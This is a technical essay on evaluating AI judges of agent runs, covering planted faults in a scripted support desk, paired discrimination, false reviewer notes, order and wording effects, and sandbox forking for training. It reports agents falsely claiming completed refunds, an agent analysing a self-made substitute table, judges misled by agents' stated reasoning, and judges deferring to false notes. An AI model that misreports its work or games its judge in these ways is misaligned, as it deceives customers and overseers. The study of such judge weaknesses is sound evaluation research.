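A fixed script, not a language model, plays the agent. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, refunds the authorised amount or escalates, and replies. A program confirms that the script breaks no rule and reaches the right outcome in every case, so nobody has to label the clean runs.

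The refund tool pays without checking eligibility, but a separate checker applies eight rules, such as requiring the refund to match the authorised amount. An agent can therefore reach the right result in the wrong way, which it couldn't do if the refund tool blocked every improper payment.

To create a fault, a program called the injector edits the script's list of calls at one step and runs the edited list in a fresh copy of the environment. There are six types:

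| Fault | What the edit does | Is the outcome still right? | Does the final reply change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated lookup | Looks up the order again instead of reading the refund policy | Yes | No |
| Invented product | Asks for the policy on a product that doesn't exist, so the call fails | Yes | No |
| Skipped check | Refunds the full price without checking eligibility | Only if there is no restocking fee | No |
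| Wrong amount | Checks eligibility, then refunds the full price despite a restocking fee | No | No |
| Early stop | Ends the run before the refund or escalation | No | Yes |
| Invented promise | Adds a false sentence to the reply, such as that a courier will collect the item tomorrow | Yes | Yes |

The replay produces new tool responses, but the agent makes no new decisions because the continuation policy is the script itself. After the failed policy lookup, the script still checks eligibility, whereas a real agent might notice the error and try again. This is enough to test whether a judge notices a fault, but it doesn't show how much the fault would lower a real agent's chance of success.

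#### Silent and loud faults

Mohammadi calls a fault silent if the outcome is still right and loud if it isn't. Here the outcome is the refund or escalation, and the wording of the reply doesn't affect it. An invented promise therefore counts as silent, even though it would probably matter to a customer who stays at home waiting for the courier.

Loud faults don't always show in the reply. When an edited run refunds too much, the reply still quotes the correct, lower amount, because the injector leaves that text alone. This is how the 300 faults divide:

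| | Reply unchanged | Reply changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Silent** | 125: repeated lookups, invented products, skipped checks at full price | 50: invented promises |
| **Loud** | 75: wrong amounts, skipped checks with a restocking fee | 50: early stops |

Silent faults also seem to be common outside this simulation. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used GPT-5 to check runs that had passed a customer-service benchmark. They found violations, such as broken policies or false statements to the customer, in 27% to 78% of these runs, depending on the agent and the type of task.

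### Comparing each fault with its clean parent

The first judge, which I'll call the outcome judge, was Qwen2.5-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters. It read the request and the final reply, but not the steps in between. Its prompt included an instruction not to treat its inability to see those steps as evidence of a fault. It assessed 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 of each fault type.

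The judge caught 84% of the loud faults, which spoil the outcome, and 45% of the silent ones, which don't. It also flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs, so it would probably have flagged some of the faulty runs even without the faults. The catch rates alone make it seem good at finding loud faults and mediocre at finding silent ones, but they probably overstate how many faults it detected.

Paired discrimination removes those cases by comparing each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

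Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

Here n is the number of pairs, b₁₀ is the number in which the judge flags only the faulty run, and b₀₁ is the number in which it flags only the clean parent. Pairs in which it flags both runs or neither cancel out. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags everything scores 0.

For example, the outcome judge's verdicts on the 50 invented promises break down like this:

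| | Clean parent flagged | Clean parent passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Faulty run flagged** | 15 | 10 |
| **Faulty run passed** | 2 | 23 |

The judge flagged 25 of the 50 faulty runs, a recall of 50%, but it also flagged 17 of their clean parents. It flagged only the faulty run in 10 pairs and only the clean parent in 2, so its discrimination is (10 − 2)/50 = +0.16.

The results for the other faults are even further from what recall suggests:

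| Fault | Recall | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated lookup | 34% | 0 |
| Invented product | 34% | 0 |
| Skipped check | 74% | 0 |
| Wrong amount | 76% | 0 |
| Early stop | 100% | +0.66 |
| Invented promise | 50% | +0.16 |

The four zeros follow from the design, because these faults change nothing the judge reads. The experiment also shows how good recall can look when the judge has no relevant information.

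Comparing edited runs with their clean parents also explains why recall varies among faults that are equally invisible. The judge flagged 33 of the 50 clean runs in which the shop owed a refund or had already paid one, but none of the 50 clean runs in the other three kinds of case. Wrong amounts occur only in cases with a restocking fee, and skipped checks only in cases where a refund is due, so both faults occur only where the judge often flags clean runs too. Repeated lookups occur in all six kinds of case. The difference between 34% and 76% recall therefore comes from the cases in which each fault occurs, not from how noticeable the faults are.

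Pairing changes the overall figures for silent and loud faults too. The judge had assessed the clean parents of 251 of the 300 faults, and the published results imply these counts:

| | Pairs | Faulty runs flagged | Clean parents flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud faults | 84 | 70 (83%) | 37 (44%) | +0.393 |
| Silent faults | 167 | 72 (43%) | 64 (38%) | +0.048 |

The +0.393 comes entirely from early stops, where the agent replies only that it is looking into the matter, and the +0.048 entirely from invented promises.

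Without paired runs, a tester could subtract the overall false-alarm rate from recall, as medical researchers do when they assess a diagnostic test. For loud faults, that would give 84% − 33% = 51 points, which is too high because these faults are concentrated in cases where the judge flags clean runs more often than average. Comparing each edited run with its own clean parent corrects for this.

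#### The same judge two months later

Mohammadi first ran the judges in August 2026 and repeated part of the experiment in October, using the same model and prompt but newer software to run the model. The answer format also differed slightly, but in a check, this alone changed no decisions. The outcome judge changed its verdict on 111 of the 400 runs. Its recall on faults that leave the reply unchanged moved by up to 54 percentage points, depending on the fault, while its discrimination stayed at zero.

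A developer who tracked only recall could easily have concluded that the judge had become much better or worse at finding those faults, when it had never been able to find them.

### A judge that checks each step

The step judge used the same model, but it read the whole run and had instructions to check each step against the shop's procedure. It caught every fault that left the reply unchanged and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. It also caught 48 of the 50 early stops. Apart from early stops, it named the right step for every fault it caught.

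The judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Suppose 5% of an agent's runs are faulty. In 10,000 runs, the judge would catch about 430 of the 500 faulty ones, but at a 3.6% false-alarm rate it would also flag about 340 clean ones. Only about 55% of its warnings would then be correct.

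The judge's one serious weakness was in detecting invented promises. It caught 9 of 50, and its discrimination of +0.18 was barely higher than the outcome judge's +0.16. In one case, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, though nothing else in the run mentioned one. The judge checked all six steps, found that each followed the procedure, and passed the run with 92% confidence.

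A keyword search of the judge's explanations for the 41 promises it missed found that at least 39 mentioned the reply and at least 11 mentioned the invented content itself. This casts doubt on the simplest explanation for the misses, which is that the judge focused on the steps and ignored the reply. In the 11 cases that mentioned the invented content, the judge seems to have noticed the claim without checking whether anything in the run supported it.

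*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found a related problem in real agents' runs on customer-service tasks. Some agents told customers that they had completed a refund or booking when the database showed otherwise. None of the five judges tested, with any of several prompts, achieved an AUROC above 0.65 at telling these runs from successful ones (guessing gives 0.5). The judges gave higher completion scores to runs in which the agent confidently said it had finished, whether or not it had succeeded. Both results suggest giving a judge a separate task of checking each claim in the reply against the tool responses, though neither study shows how well that would work.

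Asking the step judge three times and taking a majority vote didn't help. The vote caught 8 invented promises, one fewer than a single answer did, and took about three times as long. Voting can remove random mistakes, but here the judge usually made the same mistake each time.

The rule-based checker caught every invented product, skipped check, wrong amount and early stop, but no repeated lookups or invented promises. It has no rules for checking the purpose of a call or the content of the reply. Together, the checker and the step judge would miss only the 41 invented promises.

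#### A judge that flags almost everything

Mohammadi also gave the step judge's prompt to a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. This model flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Its F1 was 0.85, compared with 0.71 for the outcome judge, so a developer choosing by F1 would prefer it.

The F1 score is high because three quarters of the runs were faulty. A program that flagged every run would have 75% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 0.86. The smaller model's paired discrimination was zero on five of the six fault types. On the sixth, invented products, it was −0.06, because in three pairs the model flagged the clean parent and passed the faulty run.

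### What the judge sees and what it is asked

The step judge sees more than the outcome judge and has different instructions. To separate the effects of these two differences, Mohammadi tested all four combinations in October, using the 14-billion-parameter model. Mohammadi added 41 clean parents so that every fault had one, and published predictions before running the experiment.

| What the judge sees | What it is asked | Clean runs flagged | Discrimination, reply unchanged | Discrimination, reply changed | Discrimination, all faults |
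|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Is the request correctly resolved? | 23% | 0.00 | +0.46 | +0.15 |
| Request and reply | Is every step correct? | 16% | −0.01 | +0.49 | +0.16 |
| Whole run | Is the request correctly resolved? | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 | +0.66 |
| Whole run | Is every step correct? | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 | +0.84 |

Showing the judge the whole run raised its overall discrimination from +0.15 to +0.66, even though the question still concerned only the outcome. Asking about the steps made almost no difference when the judge couldn't see them. When it could, asking about them raised discrimination on faults with an unchanged reply from +0.69 to +1.00.

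That last improvement may not correct a mistake. The judge that saw the whole run but answered the outcome question missed 62 faults in runs with an unchanged reply, all repeated lookups or invented products. Neither kind of fault affected the refund, so passing those runs was a mistake only if the return also depends on whether the agent followed the procedure.

The judge caught 26% of invented promises when asked the outcome question and 18% when asked the step question. This fits the idea that checking steps distracts the judge from the reply, but the difference is only four runs out of 50 and could easily be due to chance.

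Studies of other kinds of judging also find that what the judge can see matters a great deal. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) varied what judges of written text could see on seven benchmarks. This mattered more than the choice among three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more.

A judge may see enough of the record to score a whole run but too little to score its steps. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) planted faults in simulated workflows and hid parts of the record. With only basic information about each event, five language models detected almost every fault, because the record showed that the final check had failed. But they named the step where the fault began at most 0.5% of the time. With the full record, they named it between 34% and 97% of the time, depending on the model.

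Extra information can also make judges less accurate if it is unreliable. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to check whether an answer cited a technical standard that a newer one had replaced. When Gemini 3.1 Pro read descriptions of both standards, it caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When the prompt also included a line from an incomplete register that wrongly listed the old standard as in force, it caught 1 of 24. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9. A judge of refunds could make the same mistake if it relied on an order database that hadn't yet recorded an earlier payment.

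### Results with more judges and real agents

Two small models on one simulated support desk are a narrow basis for general claims. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* applies the same method to agents that work with health records. It uses six judges, with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, and 416 planted faults, such as a dose ten times too large or an order for the wrong patient. Of the 193 clean parents, 137 are runs by real language-model agents and the rest are scripted.

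These are the average results when the judges had instructions to examine each step:

| What the judge sees | Discrimination, answer unchanged | Discrimination, answer changed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The above, plus tool calls | +0.46 | +0.16 | 39% |
| The above, plus tool responses | +0.81 | +0.68 | 7% |
| The above, plus the agent's reasoning | +0.81 | +0.59 | 6% |

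The results match those from the support desk. Judges that saw only the answer flagged more than half of the clean runs and could not detect faults that left the answer unchanged. The table also shows that the tool responses helped judges greatly, while the agent's reasoning added nothing overall and made misreported medical values harder to catch.

Changing the instructions had less effect here than on the support desk, shifting discrimination by at most 0.10 for a given view. This may be because even with the simplest instructions, judges had to assess whether the agent had completed the task correctly and safely, which already gives them a reason to look at the steps.

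Misreported values were the hardest faults for judges, with an average discrimination of +0.45 when they saw the whole run. Like an invented promise, a misreported value is a false statement that the judge can check against a tool response. In nine of 40 reviewed explanations from judges that had passed a run, the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record. This is further evidence that judges sometimes notice a false statement but don't treat it as a fault.

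The smallest judge, Qwen3 8B, had an overall discrimination of +0.67, so a model with 8 billion parameters doesn't necessarily flag everything. It is newer than Llama 3.1 8B and reasons at length before answering, and either could explain the difference.

### Limits of the support desk

The support desk has a short written procedure, which makes it a favourable setting for a judge that checks steps. Judges of coding or web research agents often have no such list. The models are small and date from 2024, and Mohammadi expects a frontier model to catch more of the invented promises. Those promises also use only four different sentences, so the 50 cases are weaker evidence about false promises in general than 50 differently worded ones would be.

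Another weakness is that some replies still state the old refund amount. In the 75 loud faults with an unchanged reply, the agent refunds one amount and tells the customer another. A judge that sees the whole run can notice this mismatch, but a real agent that made the same mistake might have told the customer the amount it actually refunded. The judge with the outcome question caught all 75 of these faults. It also caught all 25 skipped checks at full price, where the two amounts agree, so the mismatch can't explain all of its success.

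The clean runs are also unusually uniform, because they all come from one script. Mohammadi wrote an extra checker rule that requires calls to follow the script's exact order. The rule caught all 50 repeated lookups without flagging a clean run. But when a real model acted as the agent, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other rules had passed, often because the agent had escalated more than once. A judge could therefore get a perfect score on the support desk by treating any departure from the standard order as a fault.

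The clinical study partly tests for this. It includes 60 harmless edits, such as listing the fields of an order differently or adding a zero after a decimal, and these had little effect on the judges. But the edits are very small, and none gives the agent a different way of doing the task.

Both studies mainly use edits that lower value, so they measure how well a judge detects faults and how often it flags correct runs, but not which of two equally good actions it prefers. A judge could have a paired discrimination of 1 and still always score a search by surname below a search by order number, even for an agent that does equally well with both.

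## Can bias be isolated by leaving the actions untouched?

Planting a fault or swapping a tool call changes what the agent did, so the tester has to work out how the change affected the action's value. The tester can avoid this by leaving a finished run and its environment unchanged and varying only the context in which the judge sees them, such as a note from an earlier reviewer, the wording of the task, or the order in which the judge reads two runs.

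Suppose the agent has already refunded the right customer for the broken lamp. If the tester adds a note to the judge's prompt saying that the run failed, the customer still has the money. The return is already settled, so the tester needs neither a continuation policy nor hundreds of sampled runs. Side effects, hidden state and later consequences are identical because there is only one run. (A judge with tools could alter the environment while inspecting it, so each judgment should start from a fresh copy.)

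### A false note about an earlier review

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, applied this method to judges that can investigate for themselves. The judges received the whole run and could inspect the result by querying a database, opening files or running tests, so in principle they could check whether a note about the run was true.

The team used about 980 runs from five datasets, which covered file management, databases, web research, command-line work and software repairs. Programs determined whether each run had succeeded. Four judges each assessed every run three times, and the majority verdict counted. Each judge then assessed the run three more times with an added note saying that an expert had already reviewed it and was confident of the opposite verdict.

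The main measure is the harmful flip rate:

harmful flip rate = correct verdicts that became wrong with the note / correct verdicts without the note

For example, Claude Opus 4.7 judged 107 of 129 file-management runs correctly without a note. Adding the note made 43 of those 107 verdicts wrong, a harmful flip rate of 40%. On the other 22 runs, where Opus had been wrong, the note happened to be true, and Opus corrected 15 of its verdicts, which count as helpful flips.

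Here are the results for all four judges. The last column shows what accuracy would be if the note appeared only on runs where it was false.

| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Harmful flip rate, average of five datasets | Range across datasets | Accuracy with false notes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 40% | 36–48% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 17% | 3–27% | 66.8% |
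| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 39% | 12–77% | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 27% | 6–48% | 50.5% |

Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with false ones, so a developer who chose a judge by its ordinary accuracy would have picked the one that lost the most accuracy. Sonnet's low figure calls for some caution because Sonnet was also the agent in the command-line and software runs, and it may have been more likely to defend its own work. The 77% for Qwen comes from only 47 database runs.

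False reports of failure usually overturned more correct verdicts than false reports of success did. On the command-line tasks, they overturned 28% of correct verdicts, compared with 5% for false reports of success. Software repairs were the exception, at 21% and 36%.

#### How much of this is ordinary variation?

Unlike the measure that Lukassen and colleagues use, the harmful flip rate doesn't subtract verdicts that would have changed on repetition anyway. Taking the majority of three verdicts reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. Suppose a judge gives the right verdict on a difficult run 80% of the time. The majority of three will be wrong about 10% of the time, so about 10% of its correct majority verdicts would become wrong in a second round even without a note.

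This matters most for a weaker version of the note, a hedged remark from someone who had only glanced at the run. Judges reversed 11% of correct verdicts on average after reading it, and noise could explain some of those reversals. In the same set-up, they reversed 31% after reading the confident note. Noise should affect both versions about equally, so the 20-point difference is good evidence that the note itself changed verdicts.

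#### Is it a mistake to believe the note?

A note can change the best estimate of a finished run's value, even though it can't change the value itself. If expert reviewers are usually right, it is sensible for a judge to give their opinion some weight.

Suppose a judge inspects the environment and estimates an 85% chance that the run succeeded, and that reviewers are right 90% of the time. The odds that the run succeeded are 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. A reviewer's report of failure divides those odds by 9, which leaves 0.63 to 1, or a 39% chance of success. The judge should change its verdict, even though the change will sometimes be a harmful flip.

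This defence fails for some of the cases Brown and colleagues describe. In one, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the run with 99% confidence. With the note, it found the same 200 records and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but failed the run with 70% confidence because it deferred to the expert reviewer. The note had lowered its estimate of success from 99% to 30%. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the judge's and equally likely in both directions, that drop is justified only if the reviewer is right about 99.6% of the time.

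### What the judges did with the evidence

To find out how the note led judges astray, three language models compared each judge's investigation with and without it. They sorted harmful flips into three kinds:

- **Over-trust:** the judge reached the right conclusion and then reversed it to agree with the note.
- **Hallucination:** the judge invented evidence or a requirement that supported the note.
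- **Under-investigation:** the judge searched less thoroughly and stopped when it found something that fitted the note.

Over-trust accounted for 67% of one Claude judge's harmful flips and 75% of the other's. The two open-weight judges' failures were spread more evenly across the three kinds. Three people sorted 97 flips without seeing the models' labels, and their majority labels were 73% over-trust, 18% under-investigation and 9% hallucination. The models matched those labels 74% of the time and used the hallucination label far too often (26 cases against 9). The shares are therefore rough, but over-trust was the most common kind in both the models' and the people's labels.

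The under-investigation cases show that a note can also affect which facts a judge collects. One agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but instead analysed a 12-row table it had made itself. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real table and gave the run 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a note saying the work was complete, the judge made 11 tool calls instead of 30, never counted the real rows, and gave the run 95.

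More investigation did not reliably protect the judges from harmful flips. Flips were more common when Opus and Sonnet took more turns (correlations of +0.21 and +0.23), but less common when GPT-OSS and Qwen did (−0.27 and −0.12). These correlations are weak, and the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation. Each judge also controlled the length of its own investigation. A difficult run could both lengthen the search and make the verdict less certain, which would produce a positive correlation even if the extra searching helped. To measure the effect of investigation, a tester would have to assign turn limits at random.

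#### Reducing the effect

Brown and colleagues tested four remedies on Sonnet. The last column below is calculated from the two flip rates, assuming that the judge would get 75 of 100 runs right without a note and that the note always contradicts the judge's original verdict.

| Remedy | Harmful flip rate | Helpful flip rate | Correct verdicts per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 69 |
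| Tell the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% | 74 |
| Give it guidance based on its past runs | 8% | 13% | 72 |
| Make it cite evidence for every requirement | 16% | 19% | 68 |
| Review each failing verdict for evidence | 16% | 29% | 70 |

None of the remedies removed the effect. The simple instruction worked best, but the team wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well against other misleading context.

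The team is concerned that the most effective remedies also prevent many helpful flips. In this experiment the remedies still did more good than harm, because the judge was right far more often than the notes were. They could do more harm than good in a company whose reviewers are usually right. About a third of the helpful flips came from better investigation, which is worth keeping. In one, the judge couldn't open a web page it needed. Without the note, it assumed the agent's claim about the page was true, but with the note, it found an archived copy and saw that the claim was false.

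### Context that carries no information

A reviewer's opinion can be evidence of which run is better, but the order of two runs in a prompt is not. Swapping the runs therefore changes neither their true values nor the best estimates of them, which makes it a cleaner test of bias.

*AgentLens* includes a test of this kind on whole runs by coding agents. The judge scores the second run's advantage over the first, and then does the same with the runs swapped. If s(A, B) is the score when A comes first, the two effects separate as follows:

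- difference between the agents = (s(A, B) − s(B, A)) / 2
- effect of order = (s(A, B) + s(B, A)) / 2

When the judge compared the final results of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the score was −0.39 in one order and +0.35 in the other. The difference between the agents was therefore −0.37, in favour of Opus, and the effect of order was only −0.02. Across two pairs of agents and five measures of quality, the effect of order never exceeded 0.04 in either direction.

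These are averages, so a judge that favoured the first run in some comparisons and the second in others could still score close to zero. The judge also received a separate review of each run before comparing them, which may have made order matter less than it would for a judge that sees only the runs.

Order had more influence in the training described in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), where the judge chose the first of two agent runs about 60% of the time. If position decided some comparisons, always in favour of the first run, and the rest split evenly, then position decided about 20% of all comparisons. The training process randomized the order of the runs, so neither had an advantage on average, but the comparisons decided by position would still have added noise to the reward.

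Judges can also favour the second position, so a tester can't assume that they all favour the first. *Event2Reward* (2026) tested a trained model on 433 pairs of robot runs, each with one success and one failure. The model chose correctly 92.6% of the time when the successful run came first and 99.3% when it came second.

#### Rewording the task after the run

The tester can also reword the task after the run, when doing so can't change the agent's actions. Rewording it before the run may change them, as it did in Gupta's tests.

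Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, did this with 2,390 recorded robot runs and 21,673 paraphrases of their goals. Judges scored each run from 1 to 5. The team counted how often the same run received a failing score (1 or 2) with one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) with another:

| Judge | Synonyms only | Switching between describing the action and the desired result |
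|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 60.7% |
| RoboReward-4B, trained to score robot runs | 3.4% | 8.6% |

The rates are high partly because each run had about nine paraphrases, and a single contradictory verdict was enough for the run to count. For GPT-5.1, only 10.1% of individual paraphrases in the last column reversed the verdict given with the original wording. Three language models had to agree that a paraphrase kept the goal's meaning, and in a sample they rejected 24 of the 25 paraphrases that people thought had a different meaning. Changes of meaning therefore probably explain little of the effect. These judges assess robots, so the rates may not apply to judges of tool calls, but the same test would work with paraphrases of a customer's complaint.

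#### When the judge thinks the action is its own

Some developers ask an agent to check its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models often rate the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that they took it. In one test, models rated software changes they had written. When the changes appeared in a fresh conversation, the ratings separated working changes from faulty ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to between 0.89 and 0.92 when the conversation implied that the model had written the changes.

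The bias was weaker, and sometimes absent, when the action really came from another model or a person. This is a problem for context-only tests, which usually reuse saved runs. A tester could find that a judge treats other agents' saved actions fairly and still miss a bias that appears when the judge assesses its own actions.

#### The agent's stated reasoning

When judging unedited runs, AI judges often accept an agent's own account of its work. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) gives experimental evidence that changing only the agent's stated reasoning, while keeping every action and observation the same, can make judges approve more failed runs.

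### Preferences between actions

Run length is much harder to test than order, because lengthening an agent's run means adding actions to it, as KC does with repeated steps.

Comparing unedited runs of different lengths doesn't solve the problem. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, had judges choose between two tool-using runs in 1,171 pairs, with each pair in both orders for judges that read the runs together. Accuracy varied with the number of turns:

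| Turns | Language-model judges | Reward models that return one score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

Very short and very long runs were both harder to judge than medium ones. But the tasks also vary with length. Many of the shortest runs test whether an agent recognises that its tools are irrelevant or unavailable, while the longer ones involve planning or recovering from errors. The table therefore can't isolate the effect of length.

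Wang and colleagues also describe an "effort bias", in which judges reward unnecessary tool calls over a direct answer. They identified it by examining judges' mistakes, not by comparing runs that differed only in the number of calls, so its size is unknown.

Differences between agents cause a similar difficulty. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) examines the use of a judge's error rates on some agents to correct the success rate of another. On AgentRewardBench, the errors in the corrected rates ranged from −18.6 to +9.7 percentage points. These figures don't show which difference between the agents was responsible.

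A context-only test avoids these confounders, but it can't measure a judge's preference between actions. Suppose a judge gives 0.80 to a run in which the agent searched by surname and 0.90 to an equally good run in which it searched by order number. A false note lowers both scores by 0.20, to 0.60 and 0.70. The tester correctly measures the note's effect as −0.20 in each run, but the 0.10 bonus for searching by order number cancels out of both results.

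The same would happen if the judge favoured familiar tools, longer sequences of actions, or calls that merely look cautious, such as checking a policy the agent has already read.

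## How are alternative actions compared by forking a sandbox?

To find out whether a judge favours a search by order number over an equally good search by surname, a tester needs to know that the two are equally good. The searches give the agent different results to read, so the tester has to use what researchers call forking, which means saving the agent's environment and running the task to the end from that point, once with each search.

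Two research teams have forked sandboxes on a large scale to train agents. They looked for actions that led to different results, but a bias test needs actions that lead to equally good results.

### Saving and restoring a run

In the broken-lamp case, a tester would compare the two searches like this:

1. Let the agent work until it is about to look up the order, then pause it and save everything that could affect the rest of the run.
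2. Restore a copy, search by order number, and let the agent finish the task.
3. Restore another copy, search by surname, and let the agent finish again.
4. Run the verifier on both final states and compare the results.

The comparison is fair only if a restored copy behaves as the original would have. Li and colleagues define this condition in Counterfactual Rollout Replay, their training method for software agents. Let σ save a state s and ρ restore it. A sandbox is forkable at horizon h if any fixed sequence of h actions produces the same distribution of trajectories from the restored copy, ρ(σ(s)), as from s. Results may vary randomly, but each must be as likely in the copy as in the original. If nothing in the environment is random, both must end in the same state.

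The horizon matters because a faulty copy can match the original at first. Suppose the shop's software has a timer that closes inactive cases, and the saved state leaves it out. The next lookup gives the same response in both, but by the tenth call the original has closed the case and the copy hasn't. That sandbox is forkable at horizon 1 but not at horizon 10. A tester needs it to be forkable through the end of the longest run.

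### What the saved state has to include

| What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Files | The second branch starts with files that the first one changed |
| Running processes | A program loses unsaved work or an open login |
| Databases | The order already counts as refunded |
| Remote services | The payment company's records no longer match the shop's |
| Clock | A login or the 30-day returns window expires between branches |
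| Random-number generators | Two copies with identical database rows later respond differently, as in Liu and Lu's AppWorld test |
| Conversation | The agent in the second branch knows how the first one ended |

The agent's own random choices are an exception, because restoring them too would make every continuation of an action identical, so repeated runs would add no information.

Remote services are the hardest part, because the tester usually can't copy a system that belongs to someone else. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and is meant to keep local and remote state consistent. To save the local state, it waits for any calls in progress to finish, freezes the sandbox, and records the files and running processes. For the remote state, it keeps a list of compensating actions, which undo what the agent did. When the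 agent changes a database, for example, the software first stores the old rows and then records the keys of any new ones. To go back, it works through the list in reverse order, restoring the old rows and deleting the new ones.

The prototype can do this only for SQL databases, and it rejects requests it can't undo. An agent that had to email the customer would therefore need a simulated mail service. The method also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent uses, which wouldn't be true in a shop where several people handle refunds.

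If a service can only undo changes, a tester can try two actions one after the other but not at the same time, because changes made in one branch would appear in the other. Planarian therefore stops a forked sandbox from using such a service. Some databases, such as Neon and Dolt, can create independent branches, so the two runs can proceed at the same time.

After going back, Planarian tells the agent what happened on earlier attempts. This helps the agent recover from a mistake, but in a bias test it would give the second action an advantage over the first. Saving can also affect the result. In the team's video-game experiments, an agent whose game was saved after every step scored higher than one whose game was not saved, even when the agent could never return to the saves. Guo and colleagues suggest that saving changes the timing of the game's frames. A tester should therefore save at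 the same moments in both branches and leave out any message about earlier attempts.

Simulated environments avoid most of these problems. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, each tool's response depends only on the environment's state and the call's arguments, so the same calls from the same starting state always give the same responses. A tester can recreate any point in a run by restarting from that state and repeating the earlier calls, without having to save running programs.

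*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time needed to clone a running chip-design session, which is slow to start, from 86.5 seconds to 1.03 seconds. The clones share the original's memory and copy only the parts that change. The method covers files, processes and network connections inside the sandbox, so an outside payment service would still need separate treatment.

### Training on decisions that ended differently

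In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used forks to improve a tool-using model with 30 billion parameters. After training it on 30,395 successful runs, they let it attempt tasks in simulated environments and saved the state before up to ten of its decisions in each run.

At each saved point, the team compared three candidate decisions, the model's original one and two alternatives sampled from the same model. They restored the state for each alternative and let the model finish the task, always choosing the most likely next piece of text (greedy decoding). The original run supplied the result for the original decision, so a task needed at most 1 + 10 × 2 = 21 complete runs. A program then checked each run against a list of requirements, and a run succeeded only if it met all of them.

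The team kept a pair only if one candidate succeeded and the other failed, with at most one pair from each fork. This produced 1,150 pairs, which they used to train the model to prefer the successful decision. Here are the results:

| Benchmark | Before training on the pairs | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 85.1 | 88.2 | 3.1 |
| BFCL v4 (function calls over several turns) | 60.6 | 62.8 | 2.2 |
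| MCP-Atlas (varied real tools) | 52.8 | 56.2 | 3.4 |

These gains are useful but modest. MCP-Atlas had 89 tasks, so the 3.4-point gain there amounts to three more successful tasks. The gain on τ²-bench came entirely from its retail tasks, and the score on one of the four BFCL categories fell by 1.5 points.

Pairs like these could also test whether a judge notices bad decisions. Both actions in each pair were run, whereas the corrections in ToolPRMBench's online sampling were never run. The preferred and rejected responses average 68.4 and 69.9 tokens, so a judge that favoured longer responses would probably gain little. But the pairs can't show which of two equally good actions a judge prefers, because Yuan and colleagues discarded every tie.

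### Using the difference between two runs

Ordinary reinforcement learning often gives every action in a run the same credit. If the agent fixes a bug, its useless searches get as much credit as the edit that solved the problem. Counterfactual Rollout Replay uses forks to distinguish useful actions from useless ones.

Li and colleagues let a model with 14 billion parameters attempt a software task and then pick up to four of its decisions, favouring file edits and steps where the model was uncertain. For each one, they restore the state, sample a different action, and let the model finish. The credit for the original action is

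R(τ) − R(τ̃)

where τ is the original run and τ̃ is the forked one. The return R is either 1 or 0, so the difference is 1, 0 or −1.

In one example, the agent had to fix a problem with numerical precision. It read the test file at turn 3, found the relevant setting and succeeded. In the fork, it read the documentation instead, never found the setting, and failed. The decision to read the test file therefore got a credit of 1. The team warns that one comparison doesn't prove that the decision caused the success, since the agent also made random choices afterwards.

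If the method could repeat the comparison many times in a perfectly forkable sandbox, the average would be

Q^π(s, a) − E[Q^π(s, ã)]

The average difference is the value of the original action a minus the average value of the alternatives ã that the method might have sampled. A single difference can be far from this average. The method works because training combines results from up to 96,000 forks, which averages out much of the noise.

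#### Gains and costs

In the team's main comparison, the extra information from forks justified the computing time needed to get it. The team trained one model with forks and one without, each for 40.1 hours on the same eight H100 graphics processors. The model trained with forks solved 41.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems, and the other solved 36.7%.

When both methods instead collected the same 24,000 ordinary runs, forking scored 41.7% and ordinary training scored 36.4%, but forking took 321 H100-hours compared with 188. Saving and restoring sandboxes accounted for a large part of the difference. In a typical batch, this took 36.2 seconds, while the model spent 28.1 seconds completing the forked runs.

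The team also tested what would happen if forking cost more. Each version had 48 H100-hours for training:

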